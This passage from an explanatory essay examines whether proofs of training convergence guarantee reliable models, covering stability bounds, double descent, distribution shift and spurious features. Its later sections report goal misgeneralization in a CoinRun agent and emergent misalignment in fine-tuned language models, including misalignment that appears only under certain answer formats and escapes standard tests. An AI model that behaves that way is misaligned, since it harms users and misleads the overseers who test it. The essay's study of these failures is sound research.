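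- 64 because the model forecasts the same temperature every day;
- 4 because three days are a small sample;
- 16.8 because training stopped early.

Training for longer on the same days can remove only the 16.8. Adding more days to the training data would reduce the 4, and giving the model the date as an input would reduce the 64, although some weather would remain unpredictable.

The third part can also be negative. If GD starts at 10, it passes close to 6 on its way to 4. Stopping after five steps, at about 5.97, gives a better forecast than running to convergence.

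### Random labels

Suppose the answers in a training set are coin flips, recorded as 1 and −1, that have nothing to do with the inputs. As with the patients' shuffled diagnoses, this doesn't stop ridge regression from converging to its unique solution. But for any weights $w$, the expected squared error on new data is

$$\mathbb{E}(w\cdot x-y)^2=1+\mathbb{E}(w\cdot x)^2$$

Zero weights are therefore best, and a model that predicts the sign of $y$ is right half the time whatever its weights. With more features than examples and a very small penalty, the same model can predict every sign in the training data correctly.

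Neural networks can do this too. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every label in CIFAR-10 with one of the ten classes chosen at random, then trained image classifiers with the same settings they had used for the true labels. The table shows their results without weight penalties or random changes to the images.

| Network | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
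|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy. Random labels lengthened training only by a small constant factor. The networks could also fit images of random noise, and Inception started converging faster on these than on real images with random labels. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of more than a million random labels from 1,000 classes.

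Successful optimisation therefore can't explain why networks predict well, since it also occurs when they predict at chance. Zhang and colleagues conclude that whatever makes training easy must differ from whatever makes networks generalise. The results also count against the classical explanation that a network can in effect represent only simple rules, which would keep its training error close to its error on new data. As *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains, such a network would have a high training error on random labels, but the training error was almost zero.

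Weight penalties and similar measures don't fully explain why deep networks do well on new data. On ImageNet with random labels, the Inception network still reached 91% training accuracy with a weight penalty and dropout, which switches off random units during training. With true labels, removing all such measures lowered its test accuracy from 77.8% to 59.8%, still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing.

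When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, test accuracy fell steadily as the proportion of random labels rose, so the networks were still learning from the correct labels while memorising the wrong ones. The experiment therefore doesn't show that networks merely memorise real data, but it does mean that any guarantee of a small generalisation gap for these networks must assume something about the data. A guarantee for every dataset would have to hold for fully random labels, where the gap is about 90 percentage points.

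### Where convexity helps

Some convex losses have a guarantee that holds for every data source. It relies on stability, meaning that replacing one training example barely changes the trained model. Replacing one of the forecaster's training days with a day 12 degrees warmer raises the forecast by 4 degrees if there are three training days, but by only 0.03 degrees if there are 365.

Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, use a precise version called uniform stability. Let $A(S)$ be the model that algorithm $A$ produces from dataset $S$. The algorithm is $\varepsilon$-uniformly stable if

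$$\mathbb{E}_A\big[\ell(A(S);z)-\ell(A(S');z)\big]\le\varepsilon$$

for every example $z$ and all datasets $S$ and $S'$ of the same size that differ in one example. The average is over the algorithm's random choices.

The expected generalisation gap is then at most $\varepsilon$. To see why, suppose we replace one training example $z$ with a fresh one from the same source and retrain. The new model was not trained on $z$, so its loss on $z$ is an unbiased estimate of its loss on new data. By stability, the original model's loss on $z$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the new model's on average.

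A ridge penalty makes training stable. Suppose the gradient of the loss on a single example never has length above $G$, and let $u$ and $v$ be the minimisers of the penalised loss on $S$ and $S'$. At $v$ the gradient for $S'$ is zero. The gradient for $S$ differs in only one of $n$ examples, so its length at $v$ is at most $2G/n$. But the penalised loss has curvature of at least $2\lambda$ in every direction, so this length is also at least $2\lambda\|u-v\|$. Combining the two gives

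$$\|u-v\|\le\frac{G}{\lambda n}\qquad\text{and so}\qquad\varepsilon\le\frac{G^2}{\lambda n}$$

For logistic regression with inputs of length at most 1, $G=1$. With $\lambda=0.01$ and 10,000 training examples, the expected gap in the loss is at most 0.01. A developer can calculate this bound before collecting any data, so the bound partly meets Lipton's 2015 demand for an a priori understanding of how a model generalises.

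The bound also holds when the labels are random. No model can have an expected logistic loss below 0.69 on labels chosen by coin flips, so the training loss must average at least 0.68. The model is useless, and its high training loss shows this. Stability guarantees that the training loss is a reliable guide to performance, but it doesn't guarantee good performance.

The guarantee weakens quickly as the penalty shrinks. With $\lambda=0.00001$, the bound for the same 10,000 examples is 10, which is too large to be useful. The guarantee is also weaker for squared error, whose gradient grows with the error. With answers between −1 and 1 and $\lambda=0.01$, $G$ can be as large as 22, and a bound of 0.01 then requires about 4.8 million examples.

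Hardt and colleagues extended the argument from exact minimisers to SGD. If every example's loss is convex and smooth with constant $\beta$, and no step size exceeds $2/\beta$, they prove that

$$\varepsilon\le\frac{2G^2}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\eta_t$$

The proof compares two runs of SGD on datasets that differ in one example. In most steps, both runs use the same example, and a step on the same convex loss can't move them further apart. With probability $1/n$, SGD picks the example that differs, and the distance grows by at most $2\eta_tG$. For logistic regression with 10,000 examples and a step size of 0.01, the bound is 0.02 after one pass through the data and 0.2 after ten.

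They then bound the expected error on new data by three terms:

$$\mathbb{E}\,R(w_T)\le\mathbb{E}\,L(\hat w)+\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}+\varepsilon_{\text{stab}}$$

Here $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ is the expected gap between the training loss and its minimum, and $\varepsilon_{\text{stab}}$ is the stability bound. Longer training reduces $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ but increases $\varepsilon_{\text{stab}}$, so training to convergence doesn't necessarily give the best guarantee. Strong convexity removes this tradeoff, because the stability bound then stays of order $1/(\lambda n)$ however long training lasts.

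### Convex problems in which the minimiser fails

When a convex loss has little or no curvature in some directions, the model that minimises it may do poorly on new data. Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues constructed the first examples, and a simple variant shows how they work.

Suppose a model has 5,000 weights, and its weight vector $w$ has length at most 1. Each example consists of 5,000 coin flips, one for each weight. The loss on an example is the length of $w$ counting only the weights whose coins came up heads. This loss is convex, and $w=0$ has zero loss on every possible example.

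With ten training examples, each weight's coin has a 1 in 1,024 chance of coming up tails every time, so this will happen for about five of the weights. Setting one of these weights to 1 and the rest to zero also gives a training loss of zero. But on new examples, that weight's coin comes up heads half the time, so the expected loss is 0.5.

GD from zero would stay at the good solution, but subtracting 0.001 times the sum of the weights from the loss prevents this. The training loss is still convex and now has exactly one minimiser, which divides the whole length of $w$ equally among the weights that never had heads. If there are five such weights, the expected loss on new data is about 0.68, whereas $w=0$ still has a loss of 0. Any algorithm that provably converges to this minimiser therefore provably ends at a model that does badly on new data.

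The number of weights this construction needs grows exponentially with the number of examples. Vitaly Feldman showed in *Generalization of ERM in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2016) that some minimiser can fail even when the number of weights is only proportional to the number of examples. *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2026) constructs a problem in which every setting with a training loss close enough to the minimum fails. With $n$ examples, "close enough" means within about $n^{-3/2}$, or a millionth for 10,000 examples, ignoring constants. Optimising the training loss too precisely causes this failure, since every convex problem of this kind has a setting within about $n^{-1/2}$ of the minimum, or 0.01 for 10,000 examples, that generalises. A ridge penalty of the right size or GD with suitably small steps can find such a setting.

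A unique solution can still generalise poorly if the penalty is very small. The same paper proves that the generalisation error can be of order $1/(\lambda n^{3/2})$ for strongly convex losses with small $\lambda$. With 10,000 examples and $\lambda = 10^{-6}$, this error can be of order 1.

SGD avoids these failures if it uses each example only once, because each step then follows, on average, the gradient of $R$ rather than that of the training loss. The standard convergence theorem therefore bounds the error on new data directly, whereas convergence proofs otherwise cover only the third part of the error. If no gradient is longer than 1 and the best weights are within a distance of 1 from the start, the expected error of the averaged weights after $n$ examples is within about $1/\sqrt n$ of the lowest possible, regardless of how many weights the model has. For 10,000 examples, that bound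 is about 0.01.

Full-batch GD has no such guarantee. SGD needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ steps to come within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest expected error. Amir, Koren and Livni (2021), in *SGD Generalizes Better Than GD (And Regularization Doesn't Help)*, construct convex problems on which GD badly overfits after that many steps and needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^4$ to match SGD. For $\varepsilon=0.01$ and ignoring constants, SGD needs 10,000 steps and GD needs 100 million. Adding a penalty to the training loss makes essentially no difference to this result.

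Researchers built these worst cases on purpose, and ordinary datasets may behave much better. But a guarantee for every dataset has to cover the worst cases.

### Bounds that cover every model at once

Another way to bound the generalisation gap ignores the algorithm and considers every model that it could return. For a single classifier that someone chose before seeing the data, Hoeffding's inequality limits how far its error rate on $n$ independent examples can be from its true error rate:

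$$P\big(|\text{observed error}-\text{true error}|\ge t\big)\le 2e^{-2nt^2}$$

We can't apply this directly to training error, because the algorithm chose the model for doing well on exactly those examples. But if it chooses from a list of $N$ models, we can require the inequality to hold for all of them at once. The probability that it fails for at least one is at most $N$ times as large, so with probability at least $1-\delta$, every gap on the list is at most

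$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N/\delta)}{2n}}$$

This is a uniform convergence bound. "Convergence" here refers to observed error rates approaching true ones as the sample grows, not to training. The small Inception network has about 1.65 million parameters. If each uses 32 bits, there are about $2^{53{,}000{,}000}$ possible networks. For 50,000 examples, the bound is then about 19, or 1,900 percentage points, although an error rate can't exceed 100%.

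Better bounds count only the models that training is likely to produce. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) shows that even these bounds can fail for a linear classifier.

Suppose the label $y$ is 1 or −1. One feature equals $2y/\sqrt n$, so it always reveals the label. The other $D$ features are normally distributed noise with variance $32/D$. The weights start at zero, and training takes one gradient step of size 1 to increase the sum of $y_i\,w\cdot x_i$ over the examples, which gives

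$$w=\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i\,x_i$$

On a new example, the informative feature contributes 4 towards the correct answer. The noise features add a random amount with a standard deviation of $32\sqrt{n/D}$. With $n = 1{,}000$ training examples and $D = 1{,}000{,}000$ noise features, the standard deviation is about 1, so the classifier is wrong on about 0.004% of new examples.

On a training example, the noise features add about 32 towards the correct answer, because the weights contain a copy of that example's noise. If we reverse the sign of all the noise in the training set but keep the labels, the noise contributes −32, the total is about −28, and the classifier gets every example wrong. This reversed dataset is exactly as likely as the original, because the noise is symmetric. A uniform convergence bound must hold for nearly all datasets and all the models they produce, so it can't exclude every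 pairing of a classifier with the reversed version of its training set. The bound must therefore allow a gap of almost 100 percentage points, even though every one of these classifiers is almost perfect on new data.

We can calculate this classifier's error directly and see that it predicts well, so the example shows a failure of the proof method rather than the model. Nagarajan and Kolter limit their claim to two-sided bounds, which also cover models that do worse on the sample than on new data, and to training without an explicit penalty. They suggest stability as a possible alternative.

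Their experiments suggest that real networks behave similarly. They trained a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units to distinguish points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.1. It did well on random test points. When they moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network got all of them wrong. They also trained a five-layer network on images of handwritten digits, using one example per step. At the rate they observed, sixteen times as much data would cut the test error by about 70%, but the published bounds they checked would become more than six times as large. The bounds behaved better with larger batches.

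### Double descent and benign overfitting

The classical advice is to avoid models with so many parameters that they can fit the noise in the training data. Minimum-norm linear regression shows why this advice can fail. Suppose the answers are pure noise with variance 1, and the features are independent standard normal numbers. Zero weights are best, so any other weights add to the error on new data. With $n$ examples and $d$ features, the expected extra error is

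$$\frac{d}{n-d-1}\ \text{ if } d<n-1\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{n}{d-n-1}\ \text{ if } d>n+1$$

For 100 training examples, this gives:

| Features | Extra error from fitting noise |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 98 | 98 |
| 102 | 100 |
| 110 | 11 |
| 200 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 |

With about 100 features, there is hardly any choice in how to fit 100 answers, and the fit often needs enormous weights. With 10,000 features, many weight vectors fit the answers perfectly, and the shortest has tiny weights. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) describes the resulting pattern in networks, called double descent. As the number of parameters grows, test error first falls, then rises towards the point where the model can just fit the training data, and then can fall again.

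The second descent has a drawback when there is a signal to learn, because the minimum-norm solution can recover only the part of the true weights that is a linear combination of the training inputs. With 100 examples and 10,000 equally important features, that part has on average 1% of the true weights' squared length. Fitting the noise does little harm in this case, but the model also learns very little of the signal.

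Overfitting is benign if a model fits noisy training data perfectly and still predicts well. This can happen when a few strong features help predict the outcome and many weak ones fit the noise. For example, suppose the temperature forecaster has 10,000 extra features for each day, each a coin toss recorded as 0.01 or −0.01. The minimum-norm model reproduces −6, 4 and 14 degrees exactly on the training days by combining a constant forecast $w$ with the coin tosses, which make up the difference on each day.

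The squared length of each day's coin tosses is $10{,}000\times0.01^2=1$, and the tosses for different days are almost perpendicular. Making up a difference of $e$ degrees therefore adds about $e^2$ to the squared length of the weights. The shortest solution minimises

$$w^2+(-6-w)^2+(4-w)^2+(14-w)^2$$

This is three times the ridge loss with $\lambda=1/3$, and its minimum is at $w=3$. On a new day, the coin tosses are different and mostly cancel out, so they change the forecast of 3 degrees by only about 0.14 degrees. The model behaves like ridge regression on new data, even though it has memorised its training data.

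Zhang and colleagues found something similar on real data. They fitted the labels of a standard set of handwritten digits exactly, using a kernel method, which amounts to a minimum-norm linear model in a large set of fixed features. The test error was 1.2%, or 0.6% after they preprocessed the images, and adding a penalty didn't improve either figure. Preprocessing halved the error but increased the norm of the solution from about 220 to 390, so a small norm is only part of the explanation.

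### Guarantees for networks

Hardt and colleagues also prove a stability bound for non-convex losses, assuming that the loss on each example is smooth and lies between 0 and 1. If the step size at step $t$ is at most $c/t$, then up to constants

$$\varepsilon\lesssim\frac{T^{\,1-1/(\beta c+1)}}{n}$$

With $\beta c=9$ and 50,000 examples, this reaches 1 after about 166,000 steps, which is just over three passes through the data at one example per step. Developers usually train image classifiers for far longer. Zhang and colleagues add that uniform stability doesn't depend on the labels, so it can't explain why the same network generalises with true labels but not with random ones.

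A more recent theorem avoids this objection by making assumptions about the answers. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks*, study deep ReLU networks that predict a number. They prove that with high probability, the expected squared error exceeds the lowest possible by at most a quantity of order

$$n^{-\frac{2r}{2r+\gamma}}$$

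up to logarithmic factors. Here $r$ measures how smooth the true relationship is from the point of view of the network's NTK, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, measures how many directions the kernel can effectively use. The theorem requires $2r+\gamma>1$. With $r=1/2$ and $\gamma=1$, the bound is of order $1/\sqrt n$, so four times as much data halves it. No method can guarantee a faster rate under the same assumptions.

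In this case, GD takes only about $\sqrt n$ steps, so the guarantee depends on stopping early and doesn't require minimizing the training loss. The guarantee also applies to SGD, with about $n$ steps.

An earlier result for deep networks required a width that grew exponentially with the number of layers. Zhou and colleagues reduce this to polynomial growth, but for $r=1/2$, $\gamma=1$ and a 5% chance of failure, their result for GD still requires at least 138 billion training examples. A two-layer network would then need a width of around $10^{88}$, ignoring constants and logarithms, which is more than the roughly $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable universe. Real networks may well follow the same rate at ordinary sizes, but the theorem doesn't show that they do. The proof also keeps the network in the lazy regime, so it shows that deep networks can match kernel methods but not that they can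 beat them. A developer also can't check $r$ before training, because it describes an unknown relationship.

The crude counting bound is of little use for language models, despite their vast training data, because the tokens in a document depend on one another. Consider a model with 8 billion weights of 16 bits each, trained on 15 trillion tokens, and count how often its best guess for the next token is wrong. If the tokens were independent examples, its error rates on training data and new data would differ by at most about 5 percentage points. If we instead count documents of 1,000 tokens as the independent examples, there are only 15 billion of them and the bound rises to about 170 percentage points. Storing each weight in 4 bits would reduce it to about 86, which is still almost useless. A helpful guarantee would need much stronger compression or a way to deal with the dependence between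 tokens. Even then, it would cover only next-token errors on text from the same source as the training data, not whether the model's answers are true.

### Testing on held-out data

A held-out test gives a much stronger guarantee with far less mathematics. Since the trained model doesn't depend on the test examples, Hoeffding's inequality applies to it directly. With 10,000 independent test examples and 95% confidence, the true error rate is within

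$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2\times10{,}000}}\approx0.014$$

of the observed one, or about 1.4 percentage points. This holds for any model, however many parameters it has, and whether or not its training converged.

CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images. If they are a random sample that nobody used to choose either network, the true accuracy of the small Inception network trained on the correct labels is between 84.4% and 87.1%, and that of the copy trained on random labels is at most about 11%. Their accuracies differ this much even though both networks fitted their training data perfectly.

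The guarantee weakens if developers use the test to choose a model. If they pick the best of 1,000 models on the same 10,000 examples, the margin from the counting argument rises from 1.4 to 2.3 percentage points. If they keep adjusting a model in response to its test results, the simple calculation no longer applies, and they need fresh examples.

A held-out test measures one finished model, so it also can't provide the advance assurance that Lipton had in mind when he mentioned automatic retraining. If a hospital retrains its diagnostic model every month, it has to test each new model. The stability bound for penalised logistic regression covers every future model trained on enough data, but it limits only the expected gap between training loss and loss on new data. The hospital would still have to train each model to find out whether its loss is low.

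## What convergence implies when the data change

A hospital that retrains its diagnostic model every month fits it to last month's patients and uses it on next month's. If the two groups differ, which researchers call distribution shift, error bounds that assume new data come from the same source no longer apply. Lipton had automatic retraining in mind, so if his guarantee is useful at all, it should be useful here.

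### The retraining argument

Lipton wrote that the proof for linear models "may give some confidence that the model might behave" when a program retrains it on data nobody has seen. Spelled out, the argument has three steps:

1. The training loss is convex for every dataset.
2. Each automatic retraining therefore converges to a unique solution.
3. We can therefore rely on the retrained model.

The first step is true of the standard losses for linear models. The second needs more than convexity, but it holds for ridge regression and penalised logistic regression if GD uses a step size suited to the inputs. Even when the second step holds, the third also requires training data that represent the situations in which people will use the model, and a loss that measures what they want from it.

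Lipton heavily hedged the third step and describes both gaps elsewhere in the paper. Shoppers' preferences shift daily, so a product recommender's training data go out of date. A hiring algorithm's choices should be ethical and legal as well as good for productivity, but developers typically can't optimise ethics or legality directly.

Suppose the temperature forecaster retrains every night on the latest three readings, and the weather station switches from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Temperatures of −6, 4 and 14 degrees Celsius are now recorded as 21.2, 39.2 and 57.2. The loss is as convex as before and GD converges at the same rate, but the forecast is now 39.2 degrees Celsius instead of 4.

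The guarantee does rule out one kind of failure. A retraining run won't diverge, get stuck or end somewhere else because of a different random seed, which is worth knowing if nobody is watching. Strong convexity also limits how much the model can change from month to month. The earlier stability argument for one replaced example extends to $k$ of them, and the weights then move by at most

$$\frac{kG}{\lambda n}$$

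If penalised logistic regression is trained on records from 10,000 patients, with inputs of length at most 1 and $\lambda=0.01$, replacing ten records moves the weights by at most 0.1, so no patient's predicted probability changes by more than 2.5 percentage points. Deep networks have no comparable guarantee, since many of their predictions can change even when they are retrained on the same data.

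This limit helps only when few records change. If the whole dataset changes, as it did when the weather station switched units, the model can change just as much.

### Pneumonia and credit scores

Lipton retells a case from a 2015 paper by Rich Caruana and colleagues, in which a model that predicted the risk of dying from pneumonia gave patients a lower risk if they also had asthma. Patients with asthma had in fact died less often, because doctors had treated them more aggressively. But a hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withheld from asthma patients the treatment that had lowered their risk.

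Any model that fitted the records well would have reproduced the pattern. For example, suppose 5% of the asthma patients in the records died, compared with 10% of the others, and a logistic regression is trained with asthma as its only feature and no penalty. Its training loss has a single minimiser, which reproduces both rates exactly and gives asthma a weight of −0.75. A proof that training converges to this minimiser is therefore also a proof that the model will rate asthma patients as being at lower risk of death.

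Retraining doesn't necessarily correct the mistake. Suppose that 20% of asthma patients die without aggressive treatment, and that the hospital now gives it to them only if the model rates them as riskier than other patients. Under the first model they don't get it, and their death rate rises to 20%. The second model, trained on the new records, gives asthma a weight of +0.81, so they get the treatment again and their death rate falls back to 5%. The third model then repeats the first one's mistake. The sequence of models never converges, even though each retraining converges to a unique global minimiser.

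A doctor who saw the negative weight on asthma might well have spotted the problem, but that would be a benefit of decomposability, not of algorithmic transparency.

Lipton's other example certainly involves a linear model. FICO, an American credit-scoring company, trains its models with logistic regression and cites interpretability as a reason. One feature is the debt ratio. A borrower who owes $2,000 on a $4,000 credit limit can halve this ratio by getting the limit raised to $8,000, without becoming any more able to repay. Lipton adds that FICO and the credit bureau Experian both acknowledge that people can manipulate their credit ratings, and both even suggest guides to improving them.

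A proof of convergence would not have prevented the problem. The weights may be right for borrowers who aren't trying to raise their scores. Retraining could eventually reduce the weight on the debt ratio, but only after enough borrowers with inflated scores had failed to repay.

### Small changes chosen to mislead

Some people change a model's inputs specifically to make it fail. For a linear classifier, we can calculate the worst they can do. If an attacker can change each input by at most $\epsilon$, the weighted sum can move by at most

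$$\epsilon\sum_j|w_j|$$

The attacker achieves this by raising or lowering every input according to the sign of its weight. Suppose an image consists of 3,072 numbers and every weight is 0.05 or −0.05. Changing each number by 0.01 in this way can move the weighted sum by 1.54, which lowers a logistic regression's confidence in the right answer from 80% to 46%. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the sum by only 0.03. The calculation depends only on the finished weights, so the result is the same whether or not training provably converged to them.

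Reaching a global minimum doesn't guarantee correct answers near the training data either. *What do AI algorithms actually learn?* (Thesing, Antun and Hansen, 2019) presents a theorem that, for certain classification problems, a network with the lowest possible training loss can classify every training and test example correctly and still misclassify inputs arbitrarily close to a training example with the same correct label. A network of a different size would avoid these errors, but there is no known way to construct it. The theorem shows that such a bad minimiser exists but doesn't show that training finds it.

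Thesing and colleagues conjecture that training tends to find solutions of this kind because these solutions rely on simpler patterns that happen to match the right answers. In their thought experiment, someone learns the foreign word for "fire truck" from pictures in which every fire truck comes with a small blue line. A learner who thinks the word means "blue line" makes no mistakes until shown a fire truck without the line.

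### Spurious features in maximum-margin classifiers

Linear classifiers can make the blue-line mistake even when a completely reliable feature is available. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) proved this for maximum-margin classifiers in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. When GD trains an unpenalised logistic regression on separable data, it approaches the direction of the maximum-margin classifier.

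A feature is spurious if it matches the right answer in training but may not later. In an example from Nagarajan and colleagues, most training photographs of cows have a grassy background and most photographs of camels a sandy one. The animal's shape is an invariant feature, reliable everywhere. To rule out less interesting explanations, they assume that the invariant features always determine the answer, and that the background is unrelated to shape among animals of the same kind.

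If all cows have a shape score of 1 and all camels −1, the maximum-margin classifier ignores the background, even when nearly all the cows stand on grass. It may use the background when some animals are harder to recognise by shape. A large group is likely to include more extreme cases than a small one, so the hardest animals in the training data usually have the common background.

Suppose the hardest cow on grass has a shape score of 0.25 and the hardest cow on sand a score of 1, while the camels mirror them with the opposite signs. Let grass count as 1 and sand as −1. With weight $a$ on shape and $b$ on background, the classifier is the shortest vector that satisfies

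$$0.25a+b\ge1\qquad\text{and}\qquad a-b\ge1$$

Using shape alone would require $a=4$. The shortest solution, $a=1.6$ and $b=0.6$, is much shorter because the background contributes more than shape to the weighted sum on the hard cases. This classifier gets every training example right. But for a cow on sand with a shape score of 0.25, the weighted sum is $1.6\times0.25-0.6=-0.2$, so it classifies the cow as a camel.

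The general theorem compares two lengths. Let $\|w_{\text{all}}\|$ be the length of the shortest vector that separates all the training examples by a margin of 1 using only invariant features, and let $\|w_{\min}\|$ be the same for the minority with the unusual background. Then

$$1-2\sqrt{\frac{\|w_{\min}\|}{\|w_{\text{all}}\|}}\le b\le\frac{\|w_{\text{all}}\|}{\|w_{\min}\|}-1$$

In the example the lengths are 1 and 4, so the theorem only places $b$ between 0 and 3. The lower bound becomes informative when the minority is very small. Nagarajan and colleagues found, on images of handwritten digits, that separating more examples requires a longer vector, so the ratio of the shorter length to the longer one shrinks as the minority does. The lower bound then approaches 1, and a $b$ that large is enough for a change of background to reverse a classification.

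A proof of convergence would not have prevented this failure. GD provably approaches the unique maximum-margin direction, and the proof that the classifier will fail uses this convergence result.

Stopping GD early causes a second problem, which occurs even without any hard cases. Return to the animals with shape scores of 1 and −1, and let a proportion $p$ of them have the usual background. For GD with infinitely small steps on the exponential loss, starting from zero, we can solve for both weights:

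$$a(t)=\tfrac12\ln\big[(1+2pt)(1+2(1-p)t)\big]\qquad b(t)=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+2pt}{1+2(1-p)t}$$

As training continues, $a$ grows without limit, while $b$ rises towards a limit of $\tfrac12\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is about 1.10 when $p=0.9$. GD never removes the weight on the background, and the weight on shape outgrows it only slowly. The ratio $b/a$ is 0.17 at $t=1{,}000$ and still 0.08 at $t=1{,}000{,}000$. At $t=1{,}000$, a misleading background about six times as strong as any in training would be enough to fool the classifier. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the ratio falls at this rate, of order $1/\ln t$, for every task in their class where the hard cases cause no problem.

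They also tested networks on digits and on CIFAR-10 images with an added spurious feature. Duplicating the majority images until they outnumbered the minority ten to one made the networks more vulnerable to changes in that feature, although the copies contained no new information.

### The CoinRun agent

Something similar can happen in reinforcement learning, where an agent tries out actions and training makes those that earn reward more likely. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player must dodge enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward and always lay at the right-hand end of the level.

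When the coin was elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and carried on to the end of the level, still dodging obstacles competently. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels. A program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%, so most of the agent's successes were probably accidents.

On the training levels, going right and fetching the coin earn the same reward. Both strategies are optimal, so a proof that training finds an optimal strategy wouldn't rule out either. If training had a unique solution, every run would pick the same strategy, but it could easily be the wrong one. Langosco and colleagues expect training to favour whichever goal is easier to learn, and their agents made the same mistake across several seeds.

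Changing the data helped far more. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes another replication, in which agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level could find coins anywhere.

A guarantee of optimality becomes more useful once the data distinguish between two goals. In a maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues placed cheese at random within a region around the top right corner. The agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. An agent that was optimal on this training set could not just go to the corner and stop, because it would often miss the cheese. But it could go to the corner and search nearby, which would still fail if the cheese were on the other side of the maze.

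### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The users had not asked for insecure code, and the answers did not warn them about it. The fine-tuned model sometimes praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice when asked questions unrelated to code. Betley's team named this emergent misalignment.

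Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, report that the original misalignment rate was 20% on eight questions selected afterwards for their interesting answers, and 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. The 6% figure is the fairer estimate. Betley's team also trained two control models, one on secure code and one on the same insecure code but with requests that gave a legitimate reason for it, such as teaching. Neither became broadly misaligned in the original tests, so insecure code alone doesn't explain the effect.

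Later studies reproduced emergent misalignment, but not in every model. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues also produced it with bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, while good advice on the same subjects did not produce it. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code with two seeds each. Two models became misaligned both times, and three only once. The two that became misaligned both times had more than 200 billion parameters, and *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports lower alignment in all four large models it tested. Size can't be the whole explanation, because one of the models that Betley's team found most affected had only 32 billion parameters, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

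A proof of convergence to a global minimum wouldn't have prevented any of this. The fine-tuning loss measures how well the model predicts the insecure code, and it doesn't depend on how the model answers other questions. Getting closer to the minimum may even worsen the misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein tested models at intervals during 40 steps of training. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task by step 8 without a significant loss of alignment, but its alignment then deteriorated sharply. If training stopped before misalignment appeared, the model kept 93% of the task performance on average across the affected runs.

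Early stopping worked less well for models trained on reckless medical advice. All 12 became misaligned, and stopping early never prevented this while keeping at least 90% of task performance.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that misalignment mostly increased as the training loss fell. They fine-tuned one model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, looking for a solution with equally low loss and better behaviour on other topics. They didn't find a meaningful one, but their search was too small to rule one out.

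If training had a unique solution, testing it once would cover every rerun on the same data. But three of Schreiber and Goldstein's models became misaligned with one seed and not the other, so a test of one run could mislead a developer about the next.

An automatic test after each retraining could still easily miss misaligned behaviour if it didn't include the right questions. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful conversation. On the standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned. When they instructed it to format its answers as Python strings, the rate rose to 25%. The control with legitimate requests was also less safe than it had seemed. GPT-4.1 trained on those data gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the questions came with a classroom explanation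 like those in the training data.

### Knowing which solution training selects

A defender of Lipton might reply that these cases call for a stronger theorem, one that shows which solution training will select and not merely that it will select one. We could then examine that solution before anyone used it. This seems right, and the work on maximum-margin classifiers illustrates it. Because Nagarajan and colleagues knew which solution GD would approach, they could work out when a classifier would rely on the background. They also proved that, within their class of tasks, it won't do so if the usual and unusual backgrounds have equally hard cases and equally many examples. A developer could use this result to balance a dataset before training.

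Only scattered evidence of this kind exists for networks. Zhang and colleagues used a model's internal activity on a set of questions before fine-tuning to predict 20–50% of the variation in how harmless its answers to them would be afterwards. They also cite a finding that training produces general misalignment more easily than misalignment confined to the training topic. Wang and colleagues identified an internal feature linked to toxic characters. It sometimes revealed that a training procedure was causing misalignment before this was visible in the model's answers. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, induced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models by amplifying single features of this sort. These are measurements of particular models, and a developer can't assume that they will hold for the next one.

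Even a complete theory of which solution training selects would not identify the features that will stop being reliable. The pneumonia records do not show whether patients were at low risk or were at high risk and treated successfully, so a developer would have to learn this from the doctors.

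## Predicting training without proofs

Lipton complained that we don't understand how deep learning's optimisation methods work and can't guarantee in advance that they will work on new problems. The theorems about networks mostly address the second complaint, and they tend to require enormous widths, tiny steps or special architectures. Other researchers have worked on the first complaint by looking for equations that predict what training does in ordinary networks. They check these equations by measurement instead of proving them for every dataset.

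### Worst cases and typical cases

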